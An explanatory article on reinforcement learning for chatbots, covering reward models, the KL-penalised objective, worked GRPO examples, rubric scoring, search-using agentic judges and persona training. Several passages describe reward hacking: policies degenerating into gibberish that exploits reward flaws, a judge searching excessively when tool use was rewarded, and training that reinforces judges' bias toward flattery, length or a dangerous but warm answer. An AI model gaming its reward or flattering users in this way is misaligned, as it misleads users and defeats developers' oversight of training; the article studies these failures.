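# Training chatbots for style, creativity and accuracy with agentic reward models

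## How reinforcement learning changes a chatbot's answers

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of chatbot training. The model answers each of many prompts several times, and the developer scores the answers and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can often score answers in mathematics and programming, because they are either right or wrong. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train qualities that no short program can check, such as a warm tone, a steady personality or good prose. People or another model have to score the answers for these qualities.

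*Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's launch announcement for a new version of its Grok chatbot, illustrates the difficulty well. It compares an older and a newer model's replies to a user who writes "I miss my cat so much it hurts". The older model offers brief condolences and asks for a favourite memory. The newer model's reply is about twice as long, mentions the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep, and ends with a heart. Both replies assume that the cat has died, which the user did not say. The newer one also says that the user gave the cat a good life, which the model cannot know and which many grieving people would be glad to read.

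There is no answer key for deciding which consoling reply is better. The score could come from a program that counts words or checks for a heart symbol, a person who picks a favourite, a model trained on many such picks, or a language model given written instructions on what a consoling reply should contain. The training that follows works in much the same way in each case.

### The stages of training

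A chatbot begins as a model that continues text. In pre-training, the developer trains it on a vast body of writing to assign high probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is poor at conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta. It continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

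Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts with example answers, written by people or by existing models, and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token. This teaches the model to answer prompts. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 using fine-tuning and later training stages, answers the same question about 2006 in two sentences and stops.

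Imitation is limited because an example answer shows one acceptable reply to the cat message, but not that another would have been slightly better or which replies to avoid. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) says that a model can pick up coherence or reliability from examples that display them, but that token-by-token imitation teaches such qualities of a whole response only indirectly.

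Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot using ratings of its whole responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI, the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

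The policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one answer that the policy produces during training or, if the model can search the web or run code, one whole attempt at a task. A rollout usually gets a single score for its full length, so the score for a six-sentence reply doesn't show which sentence earned it.

### Verifiable and learned rewards

The simplest rewards come from a mechanical check, and researchers call them verifiable rewards. *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for training models that use tools, describes a typical one as +1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Verifiable rewards have limited use for writing. For example, Lambert's textbook has a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but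 not whether the poem is good.

Any score used in training is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for a quality. The gap between score and quality is small when the task is arithmetic and the check compares final answers. For the cat message, the gap is wide whatever the method, and there is a constant risk of reward hacking, in which the score rises without the quality improving.

Where no check exists, developers usually turn to a reward model, which is any model whose output serves to score rollouts. The classic kind learns from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to one prompt and choose the better, and the developer then fits a model that assigns each reply a number, r, so that the numbers predict the choices. The Bradley-Terry rule, which is older than language models, links the two:

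P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developer fits the model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the chosen reply two points higher, but 2.13 if it scores the rejected reply two points higher, so the wrongly ordered pair affects the fit much more. Such a reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of the next token.

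The rule uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change any predicted preference. Annotators compare replies to the same prompt, so the fit also doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. A reply to the cat message that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a goldfish poem that scores 2.

The method also discards information. Some annotation schemes ask how strongly a person prefers one reply, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the answer to a choice between the two replies before they fit the model. The fitted model doesn't represent disagreement between annotators either. If 73% of them like the newer cat reply and the rest find the heart cloying, the model scores that reply one point higher for everybody.

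A single training run can use both kinds of reward. In the last stage of training the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the developers combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models fitted to general preferences. More recently, developers have also used judges, which are language models that write a verdict on an answer before scoring it. For Grok 4.1, xAI reports using "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models", meaning judges that can work in several steps and call tools such as a search engine. The announcement gives no further detail of the method.

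### What the training maximises

Whatever supplies the score, the standard objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the expected reward, the average score over prompts and the policy's replies. Maximising this term alone would favour whatever text scores highest, even if it is bad. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the extreme case, in which a policy degenerates into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function.

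The second term keeps the policy near its starting point. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy produces more replies that the reference model would rarely give. Each reply contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With β at 0.1, a reply that the policy produces a hundred times as often as the reference model did incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points of reward, and must score at least that much higher to offset it.

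The number β therefore sets how much drift from the reference model a given gain in score can justify. The policy that maximises this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring reply ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at a β of 0.1, and about 148 times as likely at a β of 0.02. A run that stops early shifts the probabilities less, but in the same direction, and a quirk in the judge can easily produce a 0.1 difference in score.

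Some recent recipes omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to make exploration easier, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), whose rewards come from a rule-based verifier, also leaves it out. Both train models to solve mathematics problems with tools. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify there than for the cat message, where the reference model is one of the few things that keep the policy's writing sensible once the reward model starts giving high scores to bad replies.

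### One step of GRPO

The objective doesn't specify how to turn a score into a change in the model. A score of 0.7 should make a reply more likely if the policy's replies to that prompt usually earn 0.5, but less likely if they usually earn 0.9, so the method needs a baseline. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed this network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

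Suppose the policy writes four replies to the cat message and a judge scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. Their average is 0.05, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.224. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the mean from its score and dividing the result by the standard deviation.

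| Reply (invented for illustration) | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls small habits one misses, asks about the cat | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| Short condolence and a question | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| Five tips for coping with grief | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| Suggests getting another cat | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Every token in a reply then gets that reply's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the first reply, including those in any weak sentences, and lowers the probability of each token in the last. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a set range around its old value in one round. The update also includes the KL penalty, whose coefficient β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy then writes new replies to other prompts, and the process repeats.

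The advantages depend only on how the replies score relative to one another. They would be the same if the judge had given 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, or if it had halved every score. Even when all four replies are poor, the update reinforces the best one. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a reply that beats the average by 0.01 is reinforced slightly more strongly than the reply in the table that beat it by 0.3.

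If a mechanical check marks all four answers to a sum as right, their scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A judge that gives finely graded scores rarely produces an exact tie, so training nearly always favors some replies over others, even when they do not differ in any way a reader would care about.

Training can teach a chatbot a judge's small biases. Suppose four replies each deserve 0.60, but the judge adds 0.02 to any reply that ends with a heart, and two of them do. The scores are 0.62, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.60, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, determined entirely by the heart. The same bonus matters much less when scores are as spread out as those in the table, where it would raise the third reply's advantage by only about 0.06. But it would push in the same direction on every prompt. Over thousands of prompts, random errors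 in the judge's scores mostly cancel, while the effect of a consistent preference for hearts, length or agreement accumulates.

Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that partly fixes this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the heart example, this would shrink the advantages from ±1 to ±0.01, but they would still push the model in the same direction. A drawback is that the variant also gives less weight to hard problems on which only one or two attempts succeed, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

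### Why people cannot score every rollout

Scoring every answer by hand would take too long, even for the cat message, where people seem the natural judges. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass through a set that size produces about 9.2 million answers. At thirty seconds per answer, scoring them would take about 77,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work for one person. People also couldn't score the answers in advance, because the policy writes them during training, and each update has to wait for the scores.

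According to Lambert, vendors deliver human preference data in weekly batches, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. Teams spend most of the first weeks on calibration and expect to throw out much of the data from them.

A reward model fitted to human choices avoids the delay because it can score any number of rollouts at once. But it becomes outdated, because its training pairs came from an earlier policy and the changing policy writes kinds of replies that no annotator compared. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that an old reward model may no longer be enough to supervise the current policy, and it repeatedly retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of the older data. For qualities such as consolation or wit, each retraining requires people to choose between new pairs of replies.

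Srivastava and Aggarwal attribute the turn to AI feedback, in which a language model compares or scores answers, to the cost of human annotation. They report large savings with comparable performance. Lambert is more cautious, noting that frontier companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI feedback. Human annotators still have consistent biases, such as favoring long answers and flattery. GRPO averages out most of the noise but still trains on the bias, so it gains little from AI feedback's lower noise and is exposed to its higher bias.

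## Building a judge that reasons and uses tools

GRPO reinforces any consistent preference in the scores, so the scorer's design determines much of what a chatbot learns. The four main designs are a reward model that outputs a single number, a judge that writes out its reasons before scoring, a judge that marks against a rubric, and a judge that can also search the web and run code. The designs later in this list have more information but generally cost more per answer.

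Suppose a user asks whether to worry about lily pollen on their cat's fur. Lily pollen is poisonous to cats, so the user should ring a vet at once. One reply says this in two plain sentences. Another sympathises at length, then wrongly says that only the leaves and petals are dangerous and that a quick brush will do. The scorer should rate the first reply higher, but several common designs could easily rate the second higher.

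### One number or a written verdict

A reward model fitted to human comparisons uses the least compute of the four because it generates no text. But it can penalise the mistake about pollen only if it learned the relevant fact in training, and its score doesn't show whether a response scored well for its accuracy or its tone.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on chat questions from RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired replies. The models picked the better reply 73% to 83% of the time in the normal setting, but only 20% to 35% of the time in the hard setting, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy that far below chance means the models consistently scored replies higher for some feature that the worse ones had. Peng and colleagues cite length and style as known causes of such errors.

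Developers can instruct a judge in ordinary language, change the instructions without collecting new comparisons, and read its reasoning when a score looks odd. On the same hard pairs, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.1%, OpenAI's o3-mini 38.6%, GPT-4o 27.9% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 15.0%. The reasoning models did better than most of the reward models, but even DeepSeek-R1 only matched random guessing. GPT-4o mini did worse than all six reward models.

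The judge also has to generate text for every rollout. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a small single-pass judge used about 2,560 tokens per mathematics solution. At that rate, judging the 9.2 million answers produced in one pass through a training set the size of *DeepSeekMath*'s would take about 24 billion tokens.

A judge's written reasons can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues describe how a judge can follow a plausible but flawed solution and carry its error into the verdict. A judge that doesn't know about lily pollen can write a fluent paragraph praising the reassuring reply.

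The judge can also either compare replies or score them one at a time. Comparing is often easier, but GRPO needs a score for every reply in the group, and comparing every pair among 16 replies takes 120 judgments. Scoring each reply out of ten takes only 16, but the judge then has to weigh qualities such as warmth and accuracy against each other, and it may weigh them differently from one reply to the next.

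### Marking against a rubric

A rubric settles that trade-off in advance. It lists criteria with weights, and the judge decides whether the reply meets each one. Good features have positive weights and bad ones have negative weights. The reward is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad criteria avoided, divided by the sum of all the weights with their signs removed:

R = (Σ_good w · c + Σ_bad |w| · (1 − c)) / Σ |w|

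Here c is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 otherwise. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) get the same result by phrasing the criteria for bad features positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and giving them positive weights.

Suppose the rubric for the lily question scores replies on being correct (+5), answering the question (+3), being warm (+2) and flattering the user (−4). The absolute weights add up to 14. The plain correct reply loses only the two points for warmth and scores 12/14, or 0.86. The warm reply with the mistake about pollen loses the five points for correctness and scores 9/14, or 0.64. If the judge doesn't notice the mistake, that reply gets full marks. The table adds two more replies and shows the GRPO advantages for all four.

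| Reply (invented for illustration) | Score | Advantage | Score if the judge misses the error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.86 | +0.59 | 0.86 | −0.30 |
| Warm and correct | 1.00 | +1.18 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Warm but wrong | 0.64 | −0.29 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Warm, wrong and flattering | 0.36 | −1.47 | 0.71 | −1.51 |

When the judge misses the error, training makes the plain correct reply less likely and reinforces the dangerous one as strongly as the best reply in the group. The rubric weights correctness most heavily, but that doesn't help if the judge scores correctness wrongly.

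An empty reply scores 4/14, or 0.29, because it contains no flattery. A developer could instead subtract four points for flattery and divide by the ten positive points. GRPO would calculate the same advantages from either version, but Dr. GRPO would not, because its advantages depend on the scale of the scores.

A more serious problem is that a weighted sum lets a warm tone offset a dangerous mistake. Even when the judge catches the error, the warm wrong reply gets 0.64, and in a group of worse replies it would have a positive advantage. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a gate. It labels some criteria essential and sets the whole reward to zero if a reply fails any of them or only partly meets two of them. With correctness as an essential criterion, the warm wrong reply would score 0 and the plain correct reply would keep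 its 0.86. However, a gate does not help if the judge misses the error, and it can remove useful information, since the policy learns nothing from a group in which every reply scores zero.

Yu and colleagues at Huawei also give the judge less to decide. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model only extracts the value from the reply, and a short program compares it with the right answer. The extractor never sees the right answer, because it might copy that instead of reading the reply. The tasks are questions about images, but the judge doesn't see the images either, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a reply that never stated it.

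With these measures, the policy averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than with verifiable rewards alone, depending on the training data. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the saved version of the policy that scored best on those same benchmarks, so both averages are somewhat inflated.

### How much rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. For a medical prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient in the first four hours, the rubric requires the right formula, a recommendation of about 150 mEq and an explanation of why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit. A judge with this rubric doesn't need to know the correct dose, because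 the rubric contains it. Likewise, a rubric stating that lily pollen is poisonous would let the judge get the cat example right without searching.

During training, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula combined the results. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score out of ten. The implicit version did better overall, although its scores are harder to interpret.

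On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on bare scores out of ten. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because that test has an answer key. GPT-4o mini graded both the HealthBench answers and the training rollouts, so the policy may partly have learned what that judge rewards.

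A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer behind it:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer and the rubric each added about 8 points alone, and together they added about 12. A condolence message or a poem has no reference answer of the kind a medical question has, so the 8-point gain from the rubric alone is the closer guide to what a rubric might add there, if the result carries over at all. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, and they list dialogue among the areas that still need testing.

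They also found that the weights made little difference. Removing the essential, important and optional labels from the criteria changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria did not change it. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Having enough of the right criteria seems to matter more than weighting them precisely. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models write weak negative criteria because writing good ones requires anticipating how the policy will fail. That would be a serious weakness in a rubric for tone, where the most important failure to anticipate is flattery.

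Rubrics helped the weakest judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, they raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points, nearly to the level reached with larger judges. A developer might therefore save money by having a strong model write each rubric once and a cheap model apply it to every rollout.

### Adding a search step

If the rubric doesn't contain the fact, an agentic reward model can look it up. For the warm reply about lilies, it would pick out the claim that pollen is harmless, search for lily poisoning in cats, read a veterinary page and mark the reply as incorrect. That reply's score would fall from 1.00 to 0.64. In the group of four, the advantage of the plain correct reply would rise from −0.30 to +0.59, so the next update would make the policy more likely to produce the plain correct reply.

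A bad search result can make the judge score the wrong reply higher. If the judge found a forum post saying that pollen is safe and relied on it, the plain correct reply would lose its five points and score 0.50, while the warm wrong reply would score 1.00. Search therefore helps only if the judge finds good pages and discounts bad ones.

Peng and colleagues built RewardAgent, an early version of such a system. A language model first reads the user's request and decides which checks to run. The factuality check lists the factual claims on which two replies differ, writes queries about them, gathers evidence and gives each reply a 0 or a 1. It ignores claims that both replies make, because they don't help to choose between the two and searching for them costs money. For the two lily replies, a single query about pollen might be enough. The instruction check extracts firm requirements such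 as a word limit, writes a Python script to test each one, runs the scripts and averages the results. RewardAgent then adds these scores to the score from ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model fitted to preferences, with every weight set to 1.

RewardAgent, with GPT-4o mini running the checks, chose the better reply in 72.5% of cases, averaged over three benchmarks. ArmoRM alone scored 56.5% and GPT-4o mini alone 45.9%. On the hard RM-Bench pairs, RewardAgent reached 60.2%, higher than any other model compared. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factuality check with a single score from the same language model, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. So most of the improvement came from the step-by-step procedure, not from adding a second model's opinion.

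In all these tests, the factuality check took its evidence from the language model's own memory. When Peng and colleagues used Google search instead, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.3%. The average for a version of RewardAgent built on the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 63.2% to 62.5%, although its accuracy improved on JudgeBench, the benchmark of knowledge questions. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material.

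That is possible, but the individual results varied a lot. Searching for facts should hardly matter on pairs that test instruction-following, yet the GPT-4o mini version lost about 11 points on one such subset of 47 pairs and gained about 11 on another of 133. A two-point drop in the average is weak evidence that search does harm, but good reason not to assume that it helps.

Choosing which check to run was another weak point. When Peng and colleagues always ran the appropriate check instead of leaving the choice to the language model, the Llama version's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 52.9% to 73.1%.

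Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to train a chatbot with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They considered reinforcement learning too expensive. When ArmoRM, which judges by preference alone, chose the pairs from the model's own answers, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, dropped from 54.8% to 51.6%. With RewardAgent's added checks, it rose slightly, to 55.3%. However, DPO fixes its pairs before training begins, so the experiment does not test how well the checks keep working when the model keeps writing new answers in response to its scores.

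### Training the judge to search

RewardAgent follows a fixed procedure, whereas Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge to decide when and where to search. OpenReward receives a question and two long answers, and can search Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers or the medical database PubMed. After each search, it decides whether to search again or name the better answer.

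Hu and colleagues built pairs of better and worse answers without human labelling. A language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as the better one. This gave them more than 27,000 training pairs on general knowledge, science and medicine.

Hu and colleagues then trained the judge with GRPO. A correct verdict earned 1 point, and choosing the right search tool earned another 0.5, but only if the verdict was also correct. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching and its accuracy fell. When they rewarded tool use regardless of the verdict, it searched excessively, a small case of reward hacking.

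| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Judges with 7 billion parameters, trained on the new pairs | 68.0% | 91.3% |

The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs made in the same way. Search improved the large models by 2 to 9 points when they received only instructions on how to use it. The trained judge with search did far better, although it is much smaller. The comparison in the last row is not fully controlled because the judge without search started from a different model.

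The 91.3% should also be treated with caution, because the labels only show which answer was written with access to a document, and nobody checked that this answer was always better. Answers written from a source may have a recognisable style, and a judge could learn to detect that style instead of checking facts. The judge without search reached 68.0%, so some of the difference between the answers is visible in the text alone. On two benchmarks made by other researchers, OpenReward averaged 78.5% and a rival judge without tools averaged 78.1%. The rival was trained on about fifteen times as much data, so OpenReward used its data more efficiently, but the large advantage from search had almost disappeared.

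When Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to choose DPO pairs for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the chatbot's average score on three knowledge tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0%. With a judge that had no tools, the average rose to 47.1%. Most of OpenReward's gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the chatbot didn't improve on TriviaQA.

### Choosing a scorer for each task

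Unlike OpenReward, which applies one kind of judgment to every question, *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to find a suitable scorer for each task. RLAR starts with a library containing one general reward model. For each prompt, the agent decides whether the library already has a suitable scorer. If not, it can search Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for a specialised reward model, download it and write the code to run it. For mathematics or programming, it can write a new checking program. The system tests each new scorer before adding it to the library.

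Feng and colleagues used the resulting scores in GRPO training, so RLAR is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than RewardAgent or OpenReward. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. The agent ran on GPT-5. For comparison, they also trained the same models with GPT-5 scoring every answer directly.

| Average over all tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
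|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Trained with GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Trained with RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Feng and colleagues report a 61.9% gain for Qwen3 relative to its starting score. More than a third of that gain came from one school arithmetic test, where the score rose from 32.0 to 93.7. The comparison with the GPT-5 judge is more informative, and RLAR's advantage there is only 1 to 2 points. However, a full RLAR training run used 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens instead of about 120 million, and 72 hours of GPU time instead of 288. Once the agent has found or written a scorer, it can reuse it without running GPT-5 on every answer.

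The result was the opposite for open-ended chat. Llama scored 71.3 after training with the GPT-5 judge and 67.0 after training with RLAR, slightly below its score before training. Qwen3 scored 78.3 with the judge and 74.8 with RLAR. GPT-5 also marked the final chat answers, so this test favours models trained with GPT-5 as the judge. Still, RLAR's main strength is replacing a judge's opinion with a mechanical check, which is rarely possible in chat. The agent instead relies on reward models that other developers trained on preferences, with their usual weaknesses. It also chooses these models largely from their published descriptions, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be out of date or misleading.

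### The cost of more thorough checking

AgentV-RL, which Zhang and colleagues built mainly for mathematics, checks each solution twice. A forward check starts from the facts in the problem and tests whether each step follows from the previous one. A backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it satisfies every condition in the problem. Both checks begin with a plan, can run Python to test calculations, and end with a verdict of true or false. The system uses the probability that the judge assigns to "true" as the score, which is more finely graded than the verdict itself.

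Zhang and colleagues trained a single judge model with 4 billion parameters to do both checks, first on 15,000 worked examples and then on 50,000 more with GRPO. To test it, they had another model write 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and used the judge to pick one. Its pick was correct 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reasoning model of the same size without the new procedure and 55.4% for a conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters. They did not go on to train a chatbot with the judge.

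To reach this accuracy, the judge used an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per judgment, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the single-pass judge. Judging each of the 9.2 million answers in the *DeepSeekMath* example once would take about 77 billion tokens. Running only the forward or only the backward check would take about half the computation, and each was competitive by itself.

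The judge ran Python only 1.6 times per solution on average, and a version without Python had already improved considerably on the original model. In this case, much of the benefit of an agentic judge came from planning and checking in stages, and less came from the tools. Planning and checking in stages might also suit a chatbot's replies. In a backward check on the lily reply, a judge could assess whether the reply told the user what to do about the cat without searching for anything.

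### What developers disclose

No frontier developer has described its reward models for a chatbot's personality in nearly this much detail. xAI says it used the same reinforcement learning infrastructure as for Grok 4 to improve Grok 4.1's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It says its agentic judges could "autonomously evaluate and iterate on responses at scale". This might mean that the judges suggested revisions that Grok then learned from, or only that the usual cycle of answering, scoring and updating ran without people.

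xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is even briefer. It lists supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders, and says that these served safety training and specific capabilities. A model-based grader could be any of the four designs. Neither document identifies the judge's tools or gives its prompts, the weights of any criteria or the share of the reward that came from people.

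Nor does either report an ablation, a comparison run with one part of the system removed. To learn whether the agentic judge improved Grok's personality, xAI would have to train the same model with a simpler judge and compare the results. The published experiments can't answer that question because they concentrate on facts, firm instructions, mathematics and code. They also suggest that calling a judge "agentic" reveals little about how it reaches a verdict. OpenReward stopped searching under one version of its training, and AgentV-RL did most of its checking without running any code.

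The more detailed company accounts describe research experiments rather than the training of a flagship chatbot. Scale AI has released its rubrics for the medical and science prompts, and Huawei has published its scoring rules, including the gate and how work is divided between programs and the judge. Yu and colleagues also explain how they trained the judge that applies their rubrics. Several frontier models marked the same sample answers, and the judge learned to predict the median mark on each criterion. It reached 95.0% accuracy on held-out examples. Since the labels came from other models, that figure measures how well a smaller judge copies larger ones, including any errors that most of them share.

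## Training a tone or personality

A judge can check a medical answer against a stated dose, but a developer who wants a playful or gentle chatbot must first decide what playfulness or gentleness looks like in a reply. A judge told only to reward playfulness might reward a joke in a reply to someone whose cat has just licked poisonous lily pollen off its fur.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because they respond to each situation consistently. A useful description of a chatbot's personality therefore has to cover how its manner changes with the situation.

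### From a description to a reward

*R$^2$A* (2026), a method for training models to adopt a persona, divides the persona's description into who the persona is, how it behaves and what completed tasks look like. The part on behaviour states when each principle applies and when it does not, so that the model doesn't exaggerate every trait in every situation. OpenAI similarly limits ChatGPT's selectable personalities. If a user has chosen Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, ChatGPT should give clear, working code without Friendly's usual conversational style.

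The developer then turns the description into something a judge can score. For a playful science tutor, a rubric might give three points for explaining the reason behind an answer and two for a comparison that makes the idea clearer, but subtract five for joking about something that worries the user. The developer could also show a judge or an annotator two replies and ask which fits the description better. This is easier when the tone is hard to put into words. But the choice doesn't show why one reply was preferred, so the chatbot can learn any trait that the preferred replies happen to share.

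Neither method can detect that a policy is overusing an image across prompts, because the judge reads either one reply at a time or two replies to the same prompt. If the policy begins to use goblins for everything, a reply that compares a greasy oven to a goblin's den might still deserve its two points when read alone, and so might a reply that compares a software bug to a goblin.

Next, the developer chooses the prompts on which the tone counts. One simple design is:

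reward = r_task + w · m · r_tone

Here r_task scores the substance of the reply, r_tone scores its manner, and w sets how much the manner matters. The switch m is 1 if the prompt asks for the personality and 0 otherwise. The switch controls only the score, and the same network weights produce the replies to every prompt, so an update made with m at 1 can also change replies written with m at 0. The reward neither adds nor subtracts points for the tone when m is 0, so it does not discourage the tone there. A developer who wants to confine the tone to prompts that ask for it could include ordinary prompts in training and subtract points when the tone appears in the replies.

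To check whether a trained tone is confined to the system prompt used in training, the developer can count how often a marker of that tone appears under several system prompts, before and after training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the marker's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. If the marker appears in 60% of replies under the training prompt and 5% elsewhere, the difference is 55 percentage points, and the tone is mostly confined to the training prompt. This method works only if the developer knows which marker to count.

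### Published recipes

Most research on reinforcement learning for personas concerns characters in games and role-play, as *CustomerSim* (2026) notes. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe for training an assistant's own character in *Open Character Training*, and it does not use reinforcement learning. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately harmful one.

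Each persona had a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO, the method of training directly on pairs, then used the larger model's answers as the chosen ones and the smaller model's as the rejected ones.

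In the last stage, the model generated its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, prompted by requests such as " write a Wikipedia-style biography of yourself", and had 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on this data. They suggest that this teaches it details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) includes reinforcement learning. The researchers gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including to be honest, to favour America and to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. They chose odd preferences that the original model lacked so that any change would be easy to see. They first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on answers that followed them. Finally, they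 trained it for 60 steps with GRPO, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check each answer against the constitution.

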